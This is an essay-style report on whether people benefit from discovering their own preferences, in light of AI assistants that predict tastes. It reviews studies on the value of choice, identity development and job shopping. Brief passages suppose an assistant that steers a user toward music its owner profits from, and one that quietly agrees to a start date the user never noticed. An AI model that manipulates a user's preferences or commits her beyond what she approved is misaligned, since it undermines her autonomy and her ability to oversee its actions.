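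Perfect accuracy wouldn't remove this worry. As with teaching and planning, she might come to love either jazz or folk if the assistant recommended it. If the assistant's owner earns more from jazz, the assistant could make her a jazz lover without ever getting a prediction wrong. No one could tell from its record whether she would have chosen jazz without it.

But she could make that taste her own afterwards. In Martínez Marín's account, this kind of autonomy depends on whether a person identifies with what she likes. People lack it if they are "sheep", who adopt the taste of the moment without much thought, or "posers", who pretend to have tastes they don't. Neither description fits a woman who first ate dumplings because an assistant ordered them, knows what she likes about them, and would stop eating them if she went off them. Her taste for dumplings is as much her own as if she had found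 them by trying everything on the menu.

A preference can be a person's own even if she didn't search for it, but she does need to try the thing, think about it and be able to turn it down. If she always does what the assistant recommends, she never uses her ability to turn things down. This is more worrying for a child, who has fewer settled values to judge a recommendation by. Some philosophers argue for related reasons that children have a right to an open future.

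### Good in itself

Suppose two women end up with the same tastes, abilities, friends and total enjoyment. One searched for what she liked, while the other followed a perfect assistant and learned the same skills another way. If discovery matters only for its results, neither life is better.

Many people will feel that the first woman's life is better, but this feeling may be misleading. Every adviser they have known has sometimes been wrong, so checking for themselves has been a good habit. They may find it hard to drop that habit when they imagine an adviser that never makes mistakes.

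The fact that people refuse even information they trust completely doesn't by itself show that finding out is good in itself. A reader may avoid spoilers for a mystery novel, without suspecting they are false, because she enjoys the suspense. The perfect assistant would know that and keep quiet. To show that finding out is good in itself, an example would need a reader who had a reason to find out for herself even though she wouldn't enjoy the book more that way.

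Mill and Nguyen give only limited help on whether finding out for oneself has value of its own. The title of Mill's chapter, *Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being*, suggests that living in one's own way is part of a good life and not only a means to it. But Mill was a utilitarian, and much of the chapter is about the benefits of individuality. Nguyen deliberately leaves the question open. He thinks the value of appreciating art comes from the activity, but says the activity might be valuable for what it leads to. For instance, a person who spends a day looking at paintings may then see the rest of the world more vividly. Someone who cares only about that effect still has to look at the paintings herself, so she has as much reason as anyone to refuse a shortcut.

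The claim that finding out for oneself has value of its own is most plausible for activities that consist of finding something out, such as solving a crossword. Someone who copies in the answers hasn't solved it. Listening closely to a difficult piece of music and getting to know a friend are partly like this. Reading a menu is like this for a few people who love restaurants, but for most it is only a way of getting dinner.

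Even someone who thinks all searching is good in itself has to decide how much enjoyment to give up for it. Suppose the young woman's own choices of dinner average one point less than the assistant's. If she eats out a hundred times a year, she loses a hundred points a year by choosing for herself. She might happily accept that loss in her first year in the city but not in her tenth. She might also let the assistant order dinner every night but choose her career herself, even if it told her she was about to pick the 7 instead of the 8.

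## Satisfaction with choices people make and choices they hand over

The perfect assistant's scores already included any extra satisfaction the young woman would get from choosing for herself. A real assistant doesn't know how large that extra is, and it can be negative. Research on this uses three measures that are easy to confuse:

- whether people want to choose
- whether they enjoy choosing
- whether they are satisfied with what they end up with

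Someone might insist on picking the restaurant for a family dinner, hate the hour she spends reading reviews, and enjoy the food just as much as if her brother had picked it.

### Paying to keep control

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, used money to measure how much people want to choose. Fifty people chose between pairs of coloured shapes. Picking the right shape won £10 in some rounds and avoided a £10 loss in others. The right shape followed no rule, so people were right half the time. Choosing for themselves was therefore worth an average of £5 in a gain round and −£5 in a loss round.

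After 120 rounds, the researchers let people delegate each choice to an adviser. They explained that the advisers were algorithms and gave each one's success rate and fee, which people paid only if it was right. In a gain round, an adviser that was right 90% of the time and charged £1 would be worth 0.9 × (£10 − £1) = £8.10, compared with £5 for keeping the choice. But on average, an adviser had to be worth £8.15 before people were as likely to delegate the choice as to keep it. The difference of £3.15 is called the control premium, the amount people will give up to keep a choice. In loss rounds it was £4.18. People delegated in about 29% of rounds, but they would have earned the most by delegating in 50%.

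Overconfidence explains only part of this. People thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time, and adjusting for that belief reduces the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53. They also judged quite accurately how well they were delegating, so they seem to have known they were losing money.

Keeping control cost people less than the premiums suggest, because most advisers were either clearly worth using or clearly not. People earned about 70p a round less than they could have, and since their bonus was the average of ten rounds, a typical person lost about 70p in total. Some people may also have kept control just to have something to do, since delegating meant watching a message for two seconds while the adviser "chose".

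Distrust of algorithms can't be the whole explanation, because people also give up money to avoid relying on other people. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question. Given their own beliefs about who would be right, they should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time and gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used a different design and also found that people value the right to decide beyond what it earns them.

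*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) used experiments in France and Japan to test why people value control over decisions. It compared the desires for power, self-reliance and independence from others. People in both countries valued control, and only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect. That motive would apply to handing a decision to an AI assistant as much as to a boss, since someone who depends on an assistant isn't relying on herself.

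Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to value control because situations in which they can choose are usually more rewarding. They cite, among other work, a 2008 meta-analysis by Patall, Cooper and Robinson on choice and intrinsic motivation, which means wanting to do something for its own sake. If people did learn to value control this way, they might want less of it after using a very accurate assistant for long enough. The shapes experiment couldn't test this or show whether keeping control made people more satisfied, because they never saw how the delegated choices turned out.

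### Good options and bad ones

Botti and Iyengar (2004), in *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing*, compared people who chose something with people who had no say. The choosers were more satisfied when the options were attractive, but less satisfied when they were unattractive. If the young woman dislikes everything on a menu, she may be happier with a dish if the waiter picks it than if she does.

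People didn't predict this before they chose. The difference in satisfaction also appeared before they experienced the outcome, so the experience can't have caused it.

*Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result with money. In a simulated sales task and a card task, having a choice made people more satisfied with gains but made no difference to their satisfaction with losses. Both studies found that choosing adds to the pleasure of a good result, but their results differ on whether it makes a bad one worse. In the shapes experiment, people paid about as much to keep control over losses as over gains, so they seem to want control even where it does little for their satisfaction.

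### Parents and life support

In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied an extreme case of choosing between bad options by analysing 19 interviews with parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, and doctors had made it in the ten French cases. Guilt came up often in the American interviews, and one mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents expressed guilt.

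But the hospitals also differed in other ways. The American parents went through more changes of medical staff, and their doctors gave them more information about the alternatives. Either of these differences could have affected how they coped.

To isolate the effect of choosing, Botti and colleagues asked 177 students at Cornell University to imagine being the parent of a premature baby on a ventilator. Continuing treatment carried a 40% chance of death or severe brain damage, and stopping it meant certain death. Each student read one of three versions of the story, assigned at random. In one, the student made the decision. In the other two, the doctors decided to stop treatment, either after explaining both options or without mentioning that treatment could continue. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9 and excludes students who chose to continue treatment.

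| Rating | Student chose | Doctors chose and explained both options | Doctors chose without mentioning the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative feelings | 7.35 | 6.61 | 7.53 |
| Confidence that the decision was best | 6.77 | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| Liked having (or not having) to decide | 1.60 | 6.54 | 5.77 |
| Would have preferred the opposite role | 2.74 | 4.76 | 4.48 |

The students who chose felt a little under half a standard deviation worse than those whose doctors had explained both options and made the choice for them, even though the students who chose were more confident that the decision was right. They hated having to choose, but had little desire for the doctors to choose instead. Asking them only whether they wanted to hand over the decision would not have revealed how much they disliked making it.

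Taking the decision away helped only when the doctors had explained the alternative. Students who hadn't heard about the alternative felt as bad as those who chose. The French parents also wanted to know what was happening, even when they were glad not to decide.

In a second experiment, the doctors decided to continue treatment, while most students who had the choice decided to stop it. The students who chose still felt worse, whichever treatment they preferred, with a rating of 6.97 compared with 6.25 for those whose doctors decided. These students were only imagining a baby, so the ratings are a poor guide to how strongly real parents feel. But random assignment rules out differences between hospitals as an explanation, and the results are consistent with the interviews.

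### Blame, rejected options and commitment

Botti and colleagues explain these results by responsibility. People who make a choice feel responsible for the outcome, so they feel better about a good one and worse about a bad one. In *When Choosing Is Not Deciding*, Botti and McGill (2006) found that choosing had this effect on satisfaction when the options differed clearly, but made no difference when they were much alike. A diner who picks one of four nearly identical curries, for example, has little reason to credit or blame herself for the meal.

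A third experiment in *Tragic Choices* tested the role of responsibility more directly. For some students, the doctors added that in their opinion there was nothing else to be done but stop treatment. Without this remark, students who chose rated their negative feelings at 7.42, against 6.40 for those who didn't choose. With it, the ratings were 6.81 and 6.89. Botti and colleagues conclude that the remark made the choosers feel less responsible. That would explain why the choosers felt better, but not why the other group felt worse, which accounted for nearly half of the change in the gap between them.

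Regret over rejected options can also spoil a choice. London Business School describes a study in which people picked one of 24 chocolates from a tray with a transparent lid. Those who had to put the lid back afterwards were more satisfied with their chocolate and thought less about the others. But Gu, in a doctoral thesis at the school, finds that a sense of closure increases satisfaction with bad outcomes and reduces it with good ones. Closure keeps people from comparing what they chose with what they rejected, and that comparison is pleasant when they chose well. Gu also finds that people have little sense of when closure will help them.

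If an assistant orders a dish without mentioning the other fifty-nine, the diner may feel less regret if the dish is dull. But the Cornell students felt worse when nobody told them about the alternative. The studies dealt with decisions as different as chocolates and life support, so it is hard to say which result would apply to a job offer.

People who choose freely also tend to persuade themselves that they chose well, which commits them to their choice. Botti and colleagues suggest that this did not work for the American parents because they were reluctant to choose at all, and because such severe distress weakens people's usual ways of coping.

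Committing to a choice can make it harder to discover what a person likes. If the young woman chooses to become a teacher and rates her first year an 8, some of that 8 may come from having chosen the job. An assistant that ignored this would overestimate how much she would enjoy a similar job that someone else picked for her. It would make the same mistake if it compared her ratings of dishes she ordered with her ratings of dishes it sent.

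### Advice and decisions from AI

Newer experiments test what people want from an AI adviser. In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov showed people health and finance scenarios and four adviser designs based on moral debates about whether good outcomes matter more than a person's control. People consistently rejected the designs that restricted their autonomy. They wanted only information from an AI, but wanted a recommendation as well from a human expert.

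This is evidence about what people say they want in imagined situations. *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI*, a blog post about the study, quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov as saying that many people continue to use AI agents that make decisions for them. These people may have changed their minds after trying one, or they may accept less control to save time. The post also cites earlier research in which people followed a human's advice more readily than an AI's, but the difference almost disappeared when the AI seemed more human. A preference that depends so much on how the AI is presented may not be a settled view about what machines should do.

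The preference for human advisers seems to depend partly on competence. MIT Sloan reports three experiments in which most people preferred a human to an AI described as about equally competent, and would pay more for the human. They preferred the AI when it was more competent, or when they would have to reveal something embarrassing, such as credit card debt from frivolous spending.

*My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment on investment advice, suggests that involving a human made AI advice more persuasive mainly by increasing its emotional appeal, not by making customers think the advice was better.

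*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) treats handing a decision to an algorithm as giving up control in exchange for a better outcome, and notes that researchers now dispute the older view that people are reluctant by default. The shapes experiment fits this idea of an exchange. People delegated in about half of the rounds where the algorithm was worth using and only about 5% of those where it wasn't, so they responded to its quality, even though they wanted too much improvement before giving up control.

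Personalization might reduce people's sense of control even if it improves the result. *The AI as Stranger*, an essay on recommender systems and language models, reports that in controlled studies, personalized AI led people to accept more suggestions, edit less, and feel less autonomy and ownership. This is weak evidence because the essay doesn't name the studies. People may also feel less ownership of a result without liking it less.

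Asking for the user's approval at the end may not restore much of her control. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that someone who decides whether to use an AI's output doesn't necessarily control the action that follows. For instance, the young woman might approve an email accepting the teaching place without noticing that the assistant has also agreed to a start date.

### From chocolates to careers

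In a laboratory, researchers can give the same chocolate to someone who chose it and someone who didn't, so any difference in satisfaction must come from the choosing. They can't do this with careers, because people who choose their own jobs usually end up in different jobs from people whose parents choose for them, and the two groups differ in other ways too. Even Levitt's coin-toss study, in which chance settled some real career decisions, compared people who made a change with people who didn't, rather than people who chose for themselves with people who were told what to do.

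Botti and colleagues point out that giving up a choice is itself a decision. Most of the experiments on satisfaction took the choice away from people, but someone who asks an assistant to pick her career decides to give it up. If she ends up hating the planning office, she can still blame herself for listening to the assistant. The French parents could not blame themselves in this way, because nobody had asked them.

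A chocolate is also eaten in a minute, but in a job she would go on making choices for years, such as which projects to take on and whether to stay. These could matter more to her than who made the first choice. Any extra satisfaction from having picked the job might fade over those years, or it might grow if having picked it made her work harder at it.

The effect of having many options may also depend on what people are choosing. IESE, a business school, reports that too much choice frustrates Americans mostly when buying products, not when looking at job openings or schools. In China and Japan, the link between more options and less satisfaction was unclear even for products. So a study of people choosing chocolates is little reason to give someone a shorter list of careers.

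The shapes experiment also differs from a career choice in what the person choosing can know. Nobody could know anything useful about the shapes, so people who refused a good adviser gave up the benefit of the advice purely to keep control. The young woman may know that she dreads speaking to a room of strangers, and the assistant may not. If she keeps the choice for that reason, she isn't necessarily giving anything up.

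## Identity exploration and early commitment in young people

The young woman knows at twenty-two that she dreads speaking to a room of strangers, but she might not have known it at fifteen. Teenagers have had less time to find out what they like, and their wants are still changing, so it is harder to predict what will suit them. They may also be more likely to believe a confident prediction about who they are.

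The psychologist Erik Erikson thought the main task of adolescence was to form an identity. As Crocetti, Pagano and colleagues (2025) summarize his theory in *Promoting Adolescents' Personal and Social Identities*, children identify with various people as they grow up, and teenagers have to combine these identifications into an identity of their own that gives them a sense of direction. Those who can't stay unsure where their lives are going and don't commit to important decisions for long.

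In 1966, James Marcia made this theory measurable. He looked at whether a person had explored, meaning actively considered alternatives, and whether they had committed to a choice. The combinations give four "identity statuses", shown here with invented examples about work.

| | Has explored | Hasn't explored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has committed | Achievement: Priya tried a hospital placement and a summer on a farm, and has decided to farm | Foreclosure: Tom will be a dentist like his mother, and has never considered anything else |
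| Hasn't committed | Moratorium: Marta is torn between law and music, and is taking classes in both | Diffusion: Callum has no plans for work and isn't looking for any |

Relying on an assistant's prediction as a shortcut could easily lead to foreclosure, which means committing without exploring. Tom would still have done this if he had got the idea of dentistry from an assistant instead of his mother.

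### How the statuses change with age

*Identity status change during adolescence and young adulthood* (Kroger, Martinussen and Marcia, 2010) pooled 124 studies. In studies that followed the same people over time, an average of 36% moved towards achievement, 15% moved away from it and 49% didn't change status. Studies that compared people of different ages found that moratorium was most common at 19. Foreclosure and diffusion became rarer during the high school years, then rose and fell without a clear trend. Many people still hadn't reached achievement by young adulthood.

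*Identity Development and Social-Emotional Disorders During Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood* also found that young people's sense of a clear identity grew slowly, by only about a tenth of a standard deviation across nine studies with 8,692 participants. The review rated all nine studies as fair or poor in quality, so this figure is uncertain.

Foreclosure can last well into adulthood. *Change Within Stability* followed 105 people from age 25 to 39 and found that 15 were in foreclosure at every assessment and 22 were always in achievement. After 29, people moved between these two statuses less often than expected by chance. Someone who commits early without exploring may therefore never explore, although with so few people this is only suggestive.

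### How people in foreclosure get on

People in foreclosure have about the same well-being as people who explored before committing (achievement). *Identity Statuses throughout Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood* (Verschueren, Rassart and colleagues, 2017) summarizes earlier research in which both groups had high self-esteem and well-being, while people in moratorium and diffusion had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Crocetti and colleagues rank achievement highest on mental health and adjustment, followed by foreclosure.

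The evidence on self-esteem is less clear. Ryeng and colleagues (2013), in *Identity Status and Self-Esteem*, tested whether high self-esteem goes with having explored different identities or with having committed to one. The 18 studies with usable data didn't clearly support either, though those that sorted people into categories linked high self-esteem with commitment.

People in foreclosure do worse on measures of independent thinking. Across nine studies with 861 people, those in foreclosure scored higher than people in any other status on authoritarianism (roughly, a readiness to defer to authority and to expect others to do the same). Eleven other studies looked at "ego development", which includes how far someone has moved from following a group's rules to judging by their own standards. The odds of having reached the more independent stages were about three times as high for people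 in achievement or moratorium as for people in foreclosure or diffusion. Because this comparison groups foreclosure with diffusion, it doesn't show how people in foreclosure did on their own.

The cause of these differences is also unclear. Exploring might make people less deferential, but deferential people might also be less inclined to explore. Similarly, people who already feel well may find it easier to commit.

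Questionnaires may also put some people in the wrong status. Marcia originally used an interview, and Carlsson, Wängqvist and colleagues, in *Supplementing Tables and Figures for Lost in Translation*, refer to a "conceptual drift" between the interview and later questionnaires. Verschueren and colleagues used a questionnaire about the present, with items such as "I regularly think over a number of different plans for the future". A 26-year-old nurse who tried three careers before settling on nursing would probably disagree with that item, and could end up in the foreclosure group despite having explored a lot.

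This might partly explain two results from Verschueren and colleagues' survey of 7,906 people aged 14 to 30 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The foreclosure group was the oldest on average, and it contained 26% of the employed people but only 13% of the college students. They suggest instead that young workers often "fall into" a job without exploring much, while college encourages students to try things. Both explanations could be true. If the first is, some of the foreclosure group's apparent well-being comes from people who explored and then stopped.

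The quality of a commitment also seems to matter more than having one. A study of 9,650 students at 30 colleges and universities found the usual link between commitment and well-being, but the measured quality of those commitments accounted for almost all of it. Whether Tom's early decision serves him well may therefore depend on how well dentistry suits him.

### Searching that never settles

Exploring more than Tom does not necessarily make Marta better off. Studies of exploration and well-being gave inconsistent results until the psychologist Koen Luyckx and his colleagues divided exploration into three kinds and commitment into two. The table paraphrases one questionnaire item for each kind.

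| Process | What a person who scores high would say about herself |
| --- | --- |
| Exploration in breadth | She often thinks over several different plans |
| Commitment making | She has decided which direction to take |
| Exploration in depth | She often discusses the plans she has made with other people |
| Identification with commitment | She feels that her chosen direction will suit her |
| Ruminative exploration | She finds it hard to stop thinking about which direction to take |

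In the usual sequence, people consider several options, pick one, examine it more closely and come to feel that it is right for them. If it doesn't feel right, they may start looking again. Ruminative exploration means going over the same questions repeatedly without getting closer to an answer.

According to *Effects of a future work self writing intervention on ruminative career exploration*, Luyckx and his colleagues found that ruminative exploration was associated with distress, while the other two kinds of exploration were unrelated to well-being. So considering alternatives doesn't seem to make young people unhappy in itself. The moratorium group in Flanders scored high on all three kinds, which may be why people in moratorium often look distressed. Another 14% of the sample were in "troubled diffusion", with a lot of rumination and little commitment. Verschueren and colleagues report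 that people in this group function worst. Those in "carefree diffusion", like Callum, also had few commitments but didn't seem bothered.

Rumination may be a result of distress as well as a cause. *Identity development and the transition to adulthood under polycrisis* followed young adults for a year and found that those under more stress at the start later ruminated more and had weaker commitments. The article on the writing exercise cites a Dutch study in which young adults ruminated less as their commitments became firmer after university. Committing may have reduced their rumination, or ruminating less may have helped them commit.

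### Whose path is the norm?

In Marcia's scheme, achievement is the end point of identity development. Researchers call a move towards it "progressive" and a move away from it "regressive", and Verschueren and colleagues call it the most mature status. One objection is that this makes one culture's way of growing up the standard for everyone. Where people expect a son to take over the family farm and keep the family's religion, a young man who does so without considering alternatives hasn't failed to develop, and may have done what a responsible adult in his community does.

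*Youth anxiety in an age of uncertainty* cites research that found that identity formation is a universal task, but that the balance between autonomy and belonging varies a good deal across cultures. *Examining the Light and Dark Sides of Emerging Adults' Identity*, a study of 9,034 American college students, describes identity as a critical task "in Western societies". Researchers have confirmed that Luyckx's questionnaire works in Hungary and Spain, but that is weak evidence that it would work in Nigeria or Bangladesh.

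The objection is strongest for authoritarianism and ego development, because people who value loyalty and respect for elders may not agree that independent judgement is the better outcome. It is weaker for rumination, because someone who lies awake going over the same decision is suffering whether or not people in her culture value autonomy.

It also applies within a single country. A student has years to sample courses, but a school leaver who has to earn a living at eighteen doesn't. If the school leaver ends up in identity foreclosure, the reason may be lack of money rather than lack of curiosity.

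### What a confident prediction could do

Many teenagers already use AI systems that could make this kind of prediction. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, mostly to find information and do schoolwork. Only 12% used them for emotional support or advice. The paper also cites a finding that 72% of adolescents had tried an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act like a friend or partner. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) says teenagers also use chatbots to explore their identity, for example by trying out ways of expressing themselves or rehearsing difficult conversations.

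These surveys show how many teenagers use chatbots and roughly what for, but not how many have asked a chatbot what kind of person they are or what they should become, or what happened to those who did. Any effect on identity is therefore conjecture, though research on identity statuses gives some idea of what to look for.

A prediction could lead a young person to commit earlier. Suppose an assistant tells Marta that she is a born lawyer, and she gives up her music classes. She might feel better for having decided. But as with teaching and planning, being happy in law later wouldn't show that it was the better choice. She would also miss the classes at an age when she has the most years left to use what she learns.

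It could also relieve rumination. If Marta has spent a year going back and forth between the same two options without learning anything new, she loses little by settling the matter. But if she is ruminating because of stress, the assistant's answer won't remove the stress, and she may ask the same question again the next night.

Or the assistant could instead widen Marta's options by telling her about copyright law, music therapy and running a concert hall, none of which she had thought of. In *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), researchers asked adolescents how they would want AI to help manage health problems such as coeliac disease. They wanted it to suggest more paths but leave the final choice to them. One wanted the AI to find an Instagram page showing a day in the life of someone with the disease. An assistant could similarly show Marta a day in the life of a music therapist.

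Crocetti and colleagues pooled 17 controlled studies of psychosocial programmes that aimed to strengthen young people's personal identity. They found an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.77. If scores follow a bell curve, the average effect would put a typical participant above about 68% of people who didn't take part. This gives some reason to think that outside help can affect identity, but a chatbot that tells people who they are may have little in common with these programmes.

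The same prediction would probably affect the four teenagers differently. Callum might start thinking about work because he finally has a suggestion to argue with. Tom might consider something other than dentistry for the first time, or rule out everything else if the assistant agrees with his mother. Priya can check the prediction against real experience. Marta has the most to lose if she is still learning from her classes, but also the most to gain if she is stuck. Career tests have long made similar predictions, but a chatbot can repeat its prediction every day.

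### The right to an open future

Mill's case for choosing one's own plan of life was about adults. For children, the best-known moral argument comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who wrote in 1980 that they have a "right to an open future". It goes roughly like this:

1. Adults have a right to make certain choices for themselves, such as which religion to follow or what work to do.
2. A child can't exercise these rights yet, but will have them as an adult.
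3. Other people can violate them in advance by closing off the options before the child grows up.
4. So they must keep those options open until the child can choose.

Feinberg uses "rights-in-trust" for rights that a child can't exercise yet but that others can already violate. For example, cutting off the legs of a baby too young to walk would violate its later right to walk down the street. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) notes that the trustee protects these rights partly against the child. This matters for an assistant that does whatever a teenager asks. If a teenager wants to drop every subject that dentistry doesn't require, helping could close off options they would want at twenty-five.

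In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum (2014) objects that the argument is invalid because respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. A young child isn't autonomous yet, so there is no autonomy to respect. This objection seems too quick, because rights that people will have later can limit what others do now. For example, a company that buries poison that will leak in thirty years wrongs people who haven't been born.

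Millum's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that the right demands far too much if it protects every option an adult might want. Millum imagines Shamina, who takes a good job in another city although her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. She has closed off some of his options, but hardly anyone would say she has violated his rights. Most philosophers who cite Feinberg therefore claim only that a child should have a reasonable range of options. Millum finds that plausible, but points out that Feinberg's argument can't show which options belong in the range, so people have to decide that on other grounds, and appealing to the right then adds nothing.

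An assistant may also change what a child wants without closing off any options. Feinberg thought that the state should ideally let "the largest and most random possible assortment of influences" act on a child. A single assistant that advised every pupil in a school would be far from that. But Millum replies that adults have no right that others never influence their preferences, so influencing a child's preferences can't violate such a right in advance. On this view, the assistant may persuade Marta to study law by giving her good reasons, as a teacher may, but manipulating her would be wrong for the same reason that manipulating an adult would be.

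## What people learn by changing jobs early in a career

The young woman could take the teaching place without committing to teach for life. If it didn't suit her, she could leave and try planning. Economists call this job shopping. A worker learns how well a job suits her by doing it, and she leaves when it looks worse than what she could expect from trying another.

William Johnson published a model of job shopping in 1978. Jovanovic's *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover* (1979) presents a model in which nobody knows beforehand how productive a worker will be in a particular job, but it becomes clearer the longer she stays. Jovanovic explains turnover by differences in how well the same worker matches different employers.

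Suppose a new teacher expects to rate each year of teaching a 6, and she gives this guess the same weight as one year of experience. She rates her first year a 5 and her second a 3, so her estimate falls to (6 + 5) / 2 = 5.5 and then to (6 + 5 + 3) / 3, or about 4.7. If moving is worthwhile once her estimate drops below 5, she leaves after two years. But if she had already taught for nine years and rated each one a 6, a tenth year rated 3 would lower her estimate only to about 5.7, and she would stay.

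This is one explanation for why people become less likely to leave a job the longer they have had it. The discussion paper *Wage and Job Mobility of Young Workers* mentions another, that workers build up skills that are useful only at their own firm, so they lose more by leaving. People may also come to like whatever they have been doing, as with the supermarket shoppers and their yogurt.

In Johnson's and Jovanovic's models, a good match means the worker earns or produces a lot. But someone can be an excellent teacher and hate teaching, so evidence about pay is only indirect evidence about whether people discover what they like. The points in these examples stand for everything the worker cares about in a job, including pay.

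### Why try the riskier job first

Suppose planning is equally likely to be worth 5 or 7 to her, and teaching is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10, so both average 6. She has two working periods of equal length, and by the end of the first she knows what her job is worth to her.

| | Teaching first | Planning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The job suits her, so she stays | 10 + 10 = 20 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
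| It doesn't, so she switches | 2 + 6 = 8 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Average | 14 | 12.5 |

She should start with teaching, although it is no better on average, because she can stay if it turns out well and leave if it doesn't, as with the new café.

Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “A Theory of Job Shopping”*, works through Johnson's version, in which pay in both jobs depends partly on the same ability. For instance, teachers and planners both have to explain things to the public. How she does in one job then tells her something about the other. The expected gain from being able to switch is proportional to

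|s₁ − r × s₂|

where s₁ is the standard deviation of what she might earn in the job she tries first, s₂ is the same for the other job, and r is the correlation between them. In the example, the standard deviations are 4 for teaching and 1 for planning. If r is 0.5, the expression comes to 3.5 when she starts with teaching and 1 when she starts with planning. Unless the correlation is perfect, she always gains more by starting with the more uncertain job.

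With these numbers, for every point that planning beat her expectations, the formula would raise her forecast for teaching by two, so doing well in planning would be a reason to leave it. But nobody following the best strategy would have started in planning, so in the model people only leave jobs in which they earn less than average.

Heckman stresses that the variance has to be in true income. A sales job in which commissions swing at random from year to year is risky too, but a good year there doesn't help predict the next one, so this kind of risk gives nobody a reason to try the job.

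### The Gittins index

Listing every possible sequence of jobs becomes impractical when there are many jobs and many years. Robert Miller's 1984 model of occupational choice used a shortcut called the Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins. A job's index combines its expected pay with the value of what the worker could still learn about it. The solution is to choose the job with the highest index (Heckman 2021, *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market Turnover*).

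One way to work out the index is to ask what guaranteed job would be exactly as attractive as trying the uncertain one with the right to quit. Suppose one year is enough for her to learn whether teaching is a 2 or a 10, and she counts each year as worth d times the year before it. If G is the yearly value of the guaranteed job, then

G / (1 − d) = 6 + d × [½ × 10 / (1 − d) + ½ × G / (1 − d)].

The left side is the value of taking the guaranteed job for good. The right side is the value of teaching for one year, worth 6 on average, followed by an even chance of teaching for good at 10 a year or going back to the guaranteed job. Solving for G gives the index.

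| | Average value | Index if d = 0.9 | Index if d = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching | 6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Planning | 6 | 6.8 | 6.3 |

At d = 0.9, she should try teaching even if her alternative is a guaranteed 9. She gives up an average of 3 points in the first year, but there is an even chance that she will gain a point every year afterwards. The lower value of d might describe a woman of sixty-three who thinks each year has a 50% chance of being her last at work. She has less time to use what she learns, so she should choose any guaranteed score above 7.3 over teaching.

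If the young woman tries teaching and it turns out to be a 2, its index drops to 2 and she moves to planning. She never has to plan further ahead, because each job's index depends only on that job. This rule works only if switching is free and she learns nothing about one job from another. Miller's model leaves out the shared ability in Johnson's. *Occupational Choice, Human Capital and Learning*, by De Melo and Papageorgiou, puts something like it back into a bandit model. Workers in that model can carry part of their skills, and part of what they have learned about themselves, into another occupation.

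Jobs also differ in how fast people learn from them. In *Experimentation and job choice*, Antonovics and Golan built an index of how much different occupations reveal about a worker's skills. They found that job choices and wage growth in American data were consistent with people accepting lower wages in return for information. For example, a new graduate might accept lower pay for a year as a supply teacher because she would see ten schools instead of one.

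### How often young workers move

Topel and Ward (1992) found in *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men* that a typical young American man held seven jobs in his first ten years of work, about two thirds of all the jobs he would ever have. Pay rises from changing jobs made up at least a third of his wage growth in those years. In a 1988 working paper of the same title, they followed men every three months for up to 15 years from when they started work. Early in their careers, the men had only weak ties to any employer, but they went on to hold longer and longer jobs.

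In an earlier report, Topel and Ward (1986) found that more than 60% of young men's new jobs ended within a year, and more than a third within three months. A new job was more likely to last if the man had more work experience.

Job shopping would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if nobody learned anything on the job. If workers knew exactly what each offer was worth but good offers were rare, a worker would take a poor job first and move whenever a better offer arrived. He would change jobs often when young, get a raise at each move and eventually settle down. Topel and Ward found that the wage was the key factor in young men's decisions to change jobs, and a worker can see the wage in the offer letter. The third of wage growth that came with moves therefore includes gains from finding better-paid work as well as from discovering what suited them. A man who quit at random would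 not get the same gain, since people tend to move when they have something better to go to.

*Job Shopping Among Young Men* (Johnson, 1980), a report for the US Department of Labor, found that changing jobs in the first five years of a career improved the match between workers and jobs, but changing jobs in the next five lowered wages and made them more unequal. This fits the idea that trying out different jobs helps most early on, although a man who is still changing jobs after eight years may have problems that would have lowered his pay anyway.

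### Changing career, then changing employer

If the young woman is unhappy at her first school, she could try another school or give up teaching. Neal (1998), in *The Complexity of Job Mobility Among Young Men*, proposes that people look for a career first and then for an employer within it. This order makes sense because if she spent three years finding the best school in the city and then discovered that she disliked teaching, she would have wasted the search.

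Neal studied men who were changing jobs. Those who had already changed employers within their current career were much less likely to change careers this time. This was true even among men with similar experience in their career, so having more skills to lose can't be the only reason. Among men who had never changed employers within their current career, experience made little difference to how likely they were to leave it.

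One drawback of this order is that someone who has worked at only one school can't easily tell whether she dislikes teaching or dislikes that school. If she gives up teaching because of one bad head teacher, she makes the same mistake as the diner who never returned to a good café because the cook was ill on her first visit. An assistant could help by finding out how many other teachers have left the school and what they complained about, which doesn't require predicting her tastes.

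### Choosing a subject early or late

Students can do some of this learning before they start work. In *Discovering One's Talent*, Malamud (2009) compares England, where students apply to university to study a particular subject, with Scotland, where they usually take several subjects for two years before choosing one. Malamud wanted to find out whether university teaches people which field suits their talents and tastes, as well as giving them skills.

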